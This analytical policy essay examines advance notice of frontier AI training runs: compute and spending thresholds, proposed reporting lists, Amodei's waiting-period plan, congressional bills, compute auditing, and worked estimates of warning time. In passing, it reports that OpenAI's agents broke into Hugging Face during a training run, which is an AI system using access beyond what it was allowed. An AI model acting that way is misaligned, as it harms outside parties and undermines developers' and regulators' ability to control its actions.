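Capability tests get closer to what governments care about, but they come later. Hooker would rank models on an index of several measures, including tests for the specific risks a government is worried about, and examine the top 5–10% each year. Under *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), compute would set "a floor, not a ceiling" for a model's tier, so a dangerous test result could raise the tier but a poor showing couldn't lower it. Either approach would improve decisions about finished models. Heim and Koessler advised regulators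 against using "effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for better algorithms, because nobody agrees on how to measure it, though they thought it useful inside companies. Before training, the nearest substitute for a test is the developer's own forecast. A rule could require notice if planned compute passes the threshold or if the developer expects the model to match the leading ones, though a company could understate its forecast to avoid giving notice.

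Spending is easier to check. But a fixed limit on the cost of one run would miss more and more of the efficient models it was meant to catch, because the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years while the compute needed for a given skill falls. A threshold for a company's annual spending on all AI development is more promising, because it would count experiments, post-training and models that never go on sale. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes generic company-level thresholds as undesirable at present. This is partly justified, because a company can spend heavily on harmless products. But company-wide spending would still be useful as a second trigger for a brief notice. It would have covered OpenAI's research models in the summer of 2026 even if none of them had needed a new pre-training run.

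## Proposals for fuller notice before training

Whichever threshold a government chooses, it also has to decide what developers should report. In Europe they can send little more than a compute estimate. In January 2025 Belfield proposed a much longer list, starting from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that sixteen companies had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. The companies promised to assess their models' risks "before and during training", and to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield tried to specify those details.

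### What a developer could report

His list has eight items. Belfield proposed only some of the checks in the last column.

| What the developer reports | What a government could do with it | What officials could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Reserve testers, help the company guard against spies | Cluster size and compute |
| Expected compute | See which legal duties will apply | Cluster size and dates |
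| Training data | Prepare tests for particular dangers, such as biology | Compute and model size |
| Expected capability | Alert the agencies that would have to respond | Compute, data and earlier models |
| Plan for monitoring the run | Ask what would make the company stop | Records from the run |
| Cluster's location, owner, power source and size | Know who is responsible and what needs protecting | Satellite images, chip sales |
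| Security measures | Find weak points and offer help | Inspection |
| Planned evaluators, and their time and resources | Book tests early, object if the time is too short | Safety report at release |

Officials could use the description of the data to work out which danger to prepare for. If the data includes many DNA or protein sequences, they can arrange biological tests months before there is a model to test. But they can't foresee every danger from the data, as Mythos Preview's hacking skill showed.

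Evaluators would gain most from the last item. Belfield's example is an uplift study, which works like a medical trial and measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Such studies give better evidence than automated tests but cost more and take longer, so an evaluator who hears of a model two weeks before release can't run one. A plan on file would also let anyone check whether a company gave its testers as many weeks as it promised.

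Belfield thought that surprise was dangerous because a government that first hears of a model from a company's blog post may overreact. The American export controls of June 2026 are only a partial example, because officials had known about Mythos Preview for at least ten weeks when they barred foreigners from using its successors.

### Checking the figures against one another

Suppose a developer reports a 60-day run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 30 trillion tokens. An official can rearrange the formulas for training compute and duration to calculate how large the model will be and how many chips the run needs.

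The model would use about 1.1 trillion parameters on each token, and the run would need about 96,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak speed. If the developer's cluster has 100,000 H100s, the dates and the compute are consistent. If it has 250,000, they could finish the run in 23 days, so the official should ask what the remaining chips are doing. They may be serving customers, or the developer may have understated the compute by more than half.

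The amount of training data gives a looser check. Belfield's list doesn't include the number of parameters, so an official could only judge whether 1.1 trillion was plausible, and developers' choices vary widely. The model in this example is trained on 27 tokens for each parameter it uses, while the K2 Team trained its flagship on about 640 per parameter. I would add the parameter count to the list, so that a developer understating its compute would have to falsify at least two other figures to match.

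A determined liar could still do that, so officials also need evidence from outside the notice.

### The scheme for Britain

Mulani and Whittlestone wrote their proposal in the week that three leading AI companies promised the British government early access to their models. After interviewing policy researchers, civil servants and staff at AI companies, they proposed a voluntary pilot under the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the government's AI policy unit.

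Their training run report would cover compute, location and capability, as Belfield's list does. It would go into more detail about hardware, including the type and number of chips, how the developer connects them and how many chip-hours the run takes. It would also include the results of every evaluation the developer had run. But it would not cover the training data or how the developer protects the model's weights, so it would be less useful for spotting a biological danger or preventing a theft.

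A manager and two technical experts, perhaps on loan from other organisations, would run the pilot. That looks like too few people for 2026, when there may be 10 to 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This is a good reason to start with a few numbers that a clerk or a spreadsheet can compare, and to have the experts examine only the reports with inconsistent numbers.

To limit leaks, Mulani and Whittlestone wanted only a few trusted officials to see unredacted reports, and an agreed protocol for who could pass on which facts. Their model was the Traffic Light Protocol of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which labels information by how widely recipients may share it. Officials do have to share a warning for it to be useful, but most recipients need very little of the report. For example, a hospital can prepare for a stronger hacking model expected in about four months without knowing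 who is training it or on how many chips.

They also worried that developers might run fewer tests if they had to hand over the results. They suggested promising companies that officials would use the information only in certain ways, and perhaps protecting the companies from liability. Notice before training mostly avoids this problem because there are few results to hand over. The exception is the capability forecast, which a company's more cautious lawyers might prefer it not to make.

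### Commercial secrets

Belfield accepted that companies have reasons to keep some information private. A rival that knew when a run would end could change its own release date to compete. Details of the data could reveal a source that rivals hadn't found, or help copyright holders sue. He still wanted companies to publish a proportionate amount, so that schools and job centres could also prepare for new models, but to give full security details only to governments. For example, a company could say publicly that its security was adequate and tell the government its level on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND.

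He didn't expect trouble with competition law, which mainly restricts private exchanges between competitors. Telling a government, or everybody, is different.

Anthropic has since weakened the case for keeping training dates secret. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The public learned of the run at least 32 days before it could begin, slightly more than the month's notice that Mulani and Whittlestone wanted for government. Anthropic made the announcement weeks after listing its shares, when it had good reason to be careful about what rivals could learn. But the announcement was voluntary, and a start month is only part of one item on Belfield's list.

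### The proposals of autumn 2026

AI now does much of the research that leads to better AI. This is called recursive self-improvement when each new model speeds up work on the next. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that speed, officials who forecast from past trends in compute would expect dangerous skills to appear later than they do. They would need to know how a company does its research as well as how large its next training run is.

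In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would fill a gap in Belfield's list, because two developers could report identical runs and get very different models if AI agents had spent months improving one company's methods. Choosing a measure is difficult. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but is weak evidence of who had the ideas.

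Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants rules that go beyond disclosure. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked companies to accept embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

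The risk assessments come closest to advance notice. Companies would make one each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. A government would get advance warning from an assessment only if the company had to submit it before starting. A summary of the plan by the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, mentions no such deadline, but says that government testers or licensed third parties could block internal training as well as releases. They would have to know about a training run to block it, so a law giving them that power would need advance notice to work.

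Under the speed limit, a developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, during which staff can still use the model for safety and security work. The effect on the overall pace may be modest, although Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model of how AI might speed up its own development. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

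The wait would be more useful for warning governments than for causing delay. Someone outside the company would have to know the day training ended to check that the company had waited. If testers also got the model that day, they would have two to three months before the company used it to help build a successor, compared with at most 30 days under the June order. The wait would not have helped with Internal Model 1, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training, before the wait would have begun.

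### Objections to Amodei's plan

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", opposes this kind of regulation. In August he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. In September Sacks argued that product liability should discipline developers instead of an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought the fears were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He made all these remarks before Amodei proposed the 60- to 90-day wait, so they are objections to approval in general.

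An advantage of liability is that officials don't have to predict which model will be dangerous. But it gives a government no warning, because it applies only after the harm, and then only if the victim can find out who caused it. Sacks's argument is a reasonable objection to a power to block training, but a much weaker one to a duty to report it, because a company that has sent a notice can start on schedule without anyone's permission. In the EU, developers already have to notify the Commission, and strict liability rules will also start on 9 December.

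Others distrust the proposals because they come from Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had responded favourably to the September essay, and their support will not reassure people who worry about a cartel. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the second essay had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

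I think the worry about capture is reasonable for the waiting period. A challenger that overtook the leader would have to keep its best model out of its research for two or three months, while the leader kept using a model it had already cleared. A notice gives incumbents no comparable advantage, because any company that can pay for a 10^26 run can also pay someone to fill in a form. Officials who receive the same form from every company also depend less on what Anthropic chooses to publish.

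### Bills in Congress

Published summaries of the main federal proposals describe duties to disclose risks but do not mention a duty to report a training run before it starts.

In June, a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In September, senators proposed disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed a bill to help people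 sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

A general duty to disclose risks might cover a model in training, but companies could dispute that, as they can in Europe. Congress could avoid the dispute with a single sentence requiring developers to give notice 30 days before any training run they expect to exceed 10^26 FLOP. If the House draft's ban on state laws covered California's reports on internal use, those reports might stop before any federal notice replaced them, leaving governments with less warning than they get now.

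AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### How officials could discover a false or missing notice

Officials could start by looking for the buildings that house the chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the 96,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw about 135 megawatts. The electricity supplier would know about a load that size, and the site might be visible in satellite images. Belfield thought a one-gigawatt cluster made economic sense only for training, so its existence would reveal a training run. This is probably less true now that more people use AI, because a company can keep a very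 large cluster busy with customers' requests. Power use shows that the chips are running, but not whether they are training a model.

Cloud companies' bills could settle the question for rented chips, but a developer that owns its chips keeps those records itself.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the person responsible, the code and data, and any AI agent that launched it. The company would convert hours on different chips to a common unit and sort the work into capability research, which makes models more capable, and everything else. Work that helps both safety and capability would count as capability research. Every two weeks the company would publish the totals, an estimate of its errors, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it had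 not labelled as capability research. An outside auditor would check the figures.

This is a record of compute already used, so it can't replace advance notice. But it could reveal that a developer had failed to give notice, because a large block of capability research that matched no reported run would stand out within weeks. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough against a company trying to cheat, which could use outside chips or mislabel its research. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computation, a developer with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could still hide about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP every two weeks. At that rate, it could hide a 10^25 FLOP run in seven weeks and a 10^26 FLOP run in about 16 months. With a million chips, it could hide the larger run in seven weeks.

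A ban on training is easier to enforce than a requirement to give notice of it. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a compulsory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to run existing models. Any large training run that inspectors found would then be a violation, and they would not have to compare it with the company's reports. Few governments would accept such a pause just to make inspection simpler.

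Test scores from the finished model provide a last but poor check on whether a developer understated its training compute. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a developer that reported half the true figure would probably go undetected.

Chip logs show when a run started, but only staff and internal documents can show when the company decided on it. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying commitments and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator who sat in on planning meetings would know about a run before satellites could detect it. But a bank supervisor works for the regulator, while METR works at Anthropic by agreement with the company. Unless the law lets evaluators tell the government directly about an unreported run, officials would still depend on whistleblowers,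 who risk their careers by speaking up.

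## How many months of warning each channel gives

Even an accurate notice that arrives on time helps only if governments have enough time to act before someone can use the model. That time depends on how long pre-training takes and how soon afterwards the developer's staff, and then the public, get the model. Developers publish few of these dates, so the comparison below mixes stated dates with estimates and assumptions.

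### How long the largest runs last

Epoch AI has collected training times for notable models since 2010. Six of the models used more than 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
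| Grok 3 (2025) | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |

Grok 3 used about 32 times as much compute as Mistral Large and took two weeks less to train. Developers with more chips have apparently chosen bigger runs over shorter ones. This helps anyone relying on advance notice, because they can roughly estimate the finishing date from the start date. The 29-day run in the first section's hypothetical timeline is possible with 100,000 chips, but none of these six developers trained that quickly.

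Runs may be getting longer, though the six in the table, which span 2023 to 2025, show no growth. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but much of that increase came before the period in the table, since GPT-3 took only 15 days in 2020. Epoch also calculated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who waited and then trained for a shorter time would end up with a better model. On Epoch's trend, runs would reach that limit around 2027. If growth stalled until Grok 3 and then resumed, a run ending in mid-2026 would have taken nearly five months.

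### From the end of pre-training to release

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and was released about seven months later, on 14 March 2023, according to the timeline compiled in *GPT 6* (Thompson, 2026).

OpenAI moved much faster with GPT-5.5. According to Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model*, Sam Altman told staff in a memo on 24 March 2026 that the company had completed the initial development of a model codenamed Spud. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* described the completed stage as pre-training. OpenAI released the model 30 days later, on 23 April (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). The run may have ended some days before the memo, so the gap could be a little longer.

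The dates for GPT-6 Astra are less certain. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the model entered the EU market on 3 September. It also says that OpenAI's web crawl ran until about May and that OpenAI collected some training data as late as 6 August, four weeks before release. These dates don't show when pre-training took place. Thompson estimates that it ran from around January to around July.

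Both estimates may be wrong. By 1 August an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. If pre-training ended in July, OpenAI had at most a month to post-train the model, solve the problems and write up the solutions. That is possible if OpenAI worked as fast as it did on GPT-5.5, but it seems at least as likely that pre-training ended earlier. As for the start, Thompson quotes Altman saying on 12 March that OpenAI was training what he thought would be the world's best model. Thompson takes this to mean GPT-6, but Altman may have meant Spud, which OpenAI was also finishing that month.

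Anthropic has stated when its staff first used Claude Mythos Preview, but not when it trained the model. The limited release came 42 days after that first use. A model of the same class went on general sale on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), 105 days after the first use.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says each major model spends "months" inside its company. Epoch AI gives a more cautious estimate of weeks or months between the end of training and a public announcement. Epoch AI's estimate fits 2026 better, given GPT-5.5.

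| Model | Pre-training starts | Pre-training ends | Staff first use it | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | May 2022, calculated | August 2022, from Thompson | About September 2022 | 14 March 2023, stated |
| Grok 3 | October 2024, assumed | January 2025, assumed | Not public | 17 February 2025, from Epoch AI |
| Mythos Preview | November 2025, assumed | By 24 February 2026 | 24 February 2026, stated | 7 April 2026 (limited), stated |
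| GPT-5.5 | December 2025, assumed | By 24 March 2026, from a reported memo | Not public | 23 April 2026, stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | January 2026, estimated | July 2026, estimated | By late July 2026 | 3 September 2026, stated |

The calculations assume that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each had a 90-day training run, like Grok 3's, and that Grok 3 had the same 30-day gap between pre-training and release as GPT-5.5. For the four newer models, they also treat the end of pre-training as the start of internal use. Staff usually get access later than that, so the calculated warnings before internal use are probably a little too short.

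### GPT-5.5 through four channels

The four channels are pre-release testing, the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, an EU notice based on an estimate made before the run, and an EU notice sent two weeks after the run passes 10^25 FLOP. The worked example is GPT-5.5. Counting back 90 days from 24 March 2026 puts the start of its run on 24 December 2025.

The earliest outside test with a public date began on 2 April, when the biosecurity group SecureBio got a version of the model. That was 21 days before release and nine days after the assumed start of internal use.

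Under the US quarterly rule, a report due on 15 July 2025 would have covered plans up to 15 January 2026, including a run starting on 24 December. If OpenAI had planned the run by 15 July, officials would have known of it 252 days before internal use and 282 days before release.

Suppose OpenAI finished its compute estimate on 24 November, 30 days before the run, and took the full two weeks allowed to notify the European Commission. The notice would have arrived on 8 December, 106 days before internal use and 136 days before release.

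*EU notice after crossing.* OpenAI hasn't published the model's compute. If it was 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as in the earlier EU example, the run would have passed the threshold after 1.8 days. Notice would have been due two weeks later, about 9 January, which is 74 days before internal use and 104 days before release.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other models, as if each rule had applied at the time. It uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Mythos Preview and Astra too, and a start date of 31 January for Astra's run. Each cell gives the days of warning before internal use, then before release.

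| Model | Testing | US quarterly rule | EU, on the estimate | EU, after crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None, about 180 | No notice | 141, 322 | 66, 247 |
| Grok 3 | Not public | 187, 217 | 106, 136 | 73, 103 |
| Mythos Preview | None known, length not public | 224, 266 | 106, 148 | 74, 116 |
| GPT-5.5 | None known, 21 | 252, 282 | 106, 136 | 74, 104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | None known, length not public | 273, 323 | 181, 231 | 148, 198 |

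GPT-4 would not have triggered a US notice, because it used only about a fifth of the 10^26 threshold.

Under the American reporting calendar, a small change in a run's start date can change the warning by months. If Astra's run began by 15 January instead of on 31 January, OpenAI would have had to report it one quarter earlier, giving 415 days of warning before release instead of 323. If the run lasted only 90 days, the EU notice based on the estimate would have come 156 days before release instead of 231.

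### Shortest, typical and longest

For the three kinds of notice, the typical figure in the next table is the median of the four models from 2025 and 2026. The shortest figure is for a developer that files as late as each rule allows and releases the model 30 days after pre-training. In the crossing case, the shortest figure is also based on a run of the same size and length as Mistral Large's. The longest figure is based on Astra's estimated dates, with a start on 1 January and early filing.

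*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists when testers first got access to five recent models. Access began between 7 days (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 28 days (GPT-5) before release, with a median of 12 days. Only two of the five testers were government bodies. An AI model drafted the list from public documents, and a person spot-checked it.

| Channel | Before internal use: shortest / typical / longest | Before release: shortest / typical / longest |
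|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | None / none / none | 1 week / 12 days / 4 weeks |
| US quarterly rule | None / 8 months / 12 months | 1 month / 9 months / 13.5 months |
| EU, on the estimate | 2.5 months / 3.5 months / 9 months | 3.5 months / 4.5 months / 10.5 months |
| EU, after crossing | None / 2.5 months / 6 months | 1 month / 3.5 months / 7.5 months |

The proposed US rule gives the longest typical warning because companies would report their plans up to six months ahead. But its worst case is very poor, because a 90-day run that starts just after one filing date could be over by the next. The EU notice based on the estimate is more dependable if the developer follows the guidelines and the run is long. For a 29-day run, the shortest warning it gives before internal use would fall to about two weeks.

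If notice isn't required until a run crosses the threshold, governments lose about a month of warning for the biggest runs. They lose nearly all of it for a run like Mistral Large's, where the deadline for giving notice would fall about four days after pre-training had ended.

### When releases come weeks apart

According to Thompson's timeline, OpenAI released seven models from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 through Astra in September 2026, an average of one every 49 days. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, called one of these gaps an extremely fast turnaround. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records the release of two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 19 days after Astra.

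At that pace, a company that sent an EU notice four and a half months ahead would make two or three other releases before the model the notice described. Officials would have as many days as before, but they would find it harder to tell which notice belonged to which product, and could waste the time preparing for the wrong one. A notice needs a codename or reference number that the developer repeats when it sends the model for testing.

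Frequent releases hurt testing more directly. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, a personal newsletter, counted 23 flagship releases from seven leading developers in the first half of 2026, about one every eight days. miclchen notes that the EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks. A body that gave every flagship that long would be testing three or four at a time. If each test took 12 days, roughly what testers now get, it would be testing one or two.

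The release date also varies by country. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases up to May 2026 and found that companies sometimes launched models late in Europe or not at all. A delay gives European schools and employers longer to prepare, but it does little for European banks, because a hacker can attack them from a country where the model is already available.

### When several models share one run

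OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Spud "a new pre-train" in an interview that Thompson quotes. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-5.6, which went on general sale on 9 July, used the same base. If it did, the last EU notice about it would have been the one from 8 December, seven months before its release. That would be a longer warning than GPT-5.5 got, but a less useful one, because OpenAI would have sent it before doing any of the work that made the two models different.

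The American proposal would have a similar effect, because a new round of post-training on an old base model would trigger a report only if that round passed the threshold by itself. If it didn't, the only new warning would come from testing and whatever the developer volunteered.

OpenAI states in its EU summary that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, and that the summary's account of the training data also covers later releases in the same lifecycle. Officials can therefore learn from the summary when a new model family begins, but only on about the day of its first release.

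### When post-training takes most of the time

Longer post-training increases the warning from any notice sent before the run. Suppose a developer spends 60 days on pre-training and 120 on post-training, and lets staff use the model starting halfway through post-training. An EU notice sent 16 days before the run would arrive 136 days before internal use and 196 days before release, compared with 106 and 136 for GPT-5.5. Testers who get the model 12 days before release would get no extra warning from the longer post-training.

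But the notice would be less informative, because the developer would have written its estimate with two thirds of the work still to come, and the finishing date would be close to a guess. It is also becoming less clear what counts as finishing. OpenAI said that the large reinforcement learning run it restarted on 28 August, six days before Astra's release, was for future versions of Astra. The fortnightly compute totals that Dean and Larsen proposed would suit this kind of development better than a single notice, because they would show post-training as it grew.

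Pauses unintentionally lengthen the warning. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause after the Hugging Face breach was part of the reason for Astra's delay, so officials who already knew of the model had some extra weeks of warning.

### What a government could do with the time

Belfield says early notice would make it easier to book evaluators and to prepare cyber defences, police, schools, universities and retraining services. He doesn't estimate how long any of these preparations would take, but events of the past year give rough figures for some.

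| Measure | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Warn business leaders | British ministers' letter after the Mythos Preview announcement | 8 days |
| Evaluate one model | Minimum in the EU Code for most systemic risks | 20 working days |
| Design a review process | US framework under the June 2026 order | 60 days |
| Give an agency secure access | ENISA, from Anthropic's offer to confirmed testing | About 100 days |
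| Hire more specialists | The Commission's request for 38 more AI Office staff | At least until the next annual budget |

The American export order caused part of ENISA's wait, so setting up secure access may take less than 100 days without such an obstacle. Even so, only the first of these measures fits into a 12-day warning. A typical EU notice on the estimate would leave time for everything except the hiring. The proposed US rule might have left time for some of the hiring too.

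Advance notice of a training run would let evaluators reserve staff and machines, sign contracts and build their tests before the model arrives. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It declined to formally assess the model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop, according to miclchen's list. Apollo could have built some of those experiments earlier, using an older model. Others probably depended on what the new model did, so advance notice would not have helped with them.

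*Software repairs* take longer than any test window, as the backlog of unpatched flaws from Mythos Preview showed. A maintainer can't repair a flaw that nobody has described, so a compute figure doesn't help with repairs. A company can, however, prepare by listing the software it runs, putting a repair team on call and practising installing urgent updates without breaking anything.

Restricting a release can allow more time for repairs than testing does. Nine weeks passed between the limited release of Mythos Preview and the general release of a model in its class. OpenAI also limited Astra to businesses at first so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

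A competitor can cut that time short, as OpenAI did when it put the similarly capable GPT-5.5 on sale only 16 days after the limited release of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's safeguards gave defenders some extra protection, but the nine weeks were less useful than they seemed. If every developer had filed notices, an official would have seen that OpenAI was due to finish a very large run at about the time Anthropic was preparing its release, which no test of Mythos Preview could have shown. The official could then have told defenders not to count on being the only ones with such a capable model for long.

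A first agency briefing takes days, so even a late warning leaves time for one. Extra months help mainly with the decisions that follow, such as who may use the model and who pays for repairs. The US Commerce Department's proposal for quarterly reports, published in the Federal Register, mentions investing in the defence industry to counteract dangerous capabilities, a response that takes far longer than a few weeks.

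Belfield's case seems weakest for public services. A head teacher who learns that a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP will arrive in the spring can't tell from this which homework it will make pointless. Several other models will also come out before the end of the school year, so schools and job centres would do better to plan for the general trend. The case is somewhat stronger for police, since a forecast that a model will be much better at fraud or hacking could justify extra training for officers, but a bare notice wouldn't include such a forecast.

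### Vague notice, specific findings, and both in turn

Suppose a water company needs ten weeks to protect itself against a new AI model that can hack. It spends six weeks on general preparation, such as listing its software and organising a repair team, and four weeks repairing particular flaws. It can start the repairs only once someone has told it what the flaws are. These durations are invented to illustrate how the two kinds of warning combine.

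| What the company learns | When it finishes |
|---|---|
| Test findings 12 days before release, no earlier notice | 58 days after release |
| Notice months ahead, findings only on release day | 28 days after release |
| Notice months ahead, then findings 12 days before release | 16 days after release |
| Findings 12 days before a nine-week limited release, no earlier notice | 5 days before general release |
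| Notice months ahead, then findings 12 days before a nine-week limited release | 47 days before general release |

Early notice is more useful than late findings in this example because general preparation takes longer than the repairs. If preparation took one week and the repairs took nine, late findings would be more useful. The limited release helps more than either, so advance notice matters most when a developer goes straight to general sale. It also matters when a competitor does so first.

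One objection is that the water company should do the first six weeks of work anyway, since models are already known to be getting better at hacking and a notice adds only a date. This is largely right, and it gets stronger with each notice, because a company that has listed its software once doesn't have to start again for the next model. But a date can still help, because organisations often act only when they have one to meet. ENISA's experience supports this a little. The agency could see throughout 2025 that AI was becoming relevant to its work, yet talks about secure access began in earnest only after Anthropic's offer. However, an offer of the model is much more concrete than a compute figure in a form, and an agency may need something that concrete before it acts.

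Hospitals and banks would also soon ignore an agency that alerted them to every planned run, since there is a flagship release about every eight days. So the early notice should go to a few officials who book testers and check that secure access works, most of whom can do this without alarming anyone.

The developer finds out what its model can do after the notice of the training run and before the pre-release tests. Altman demonstrated Astra to policymakers and regulators in Washington in the last week of July, about five weeks before release, according to a report that Thompson quotes. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August, 27 days before release, that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the model. Officials therefore had more than twice as much warning of a dangerous hacking model as a typical test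 would have given them.

That is early enough to warn the organisations that run critical services and specific enough to give them a reason to act. The details of each flaw can then go to the software's maintainers when testers find it.
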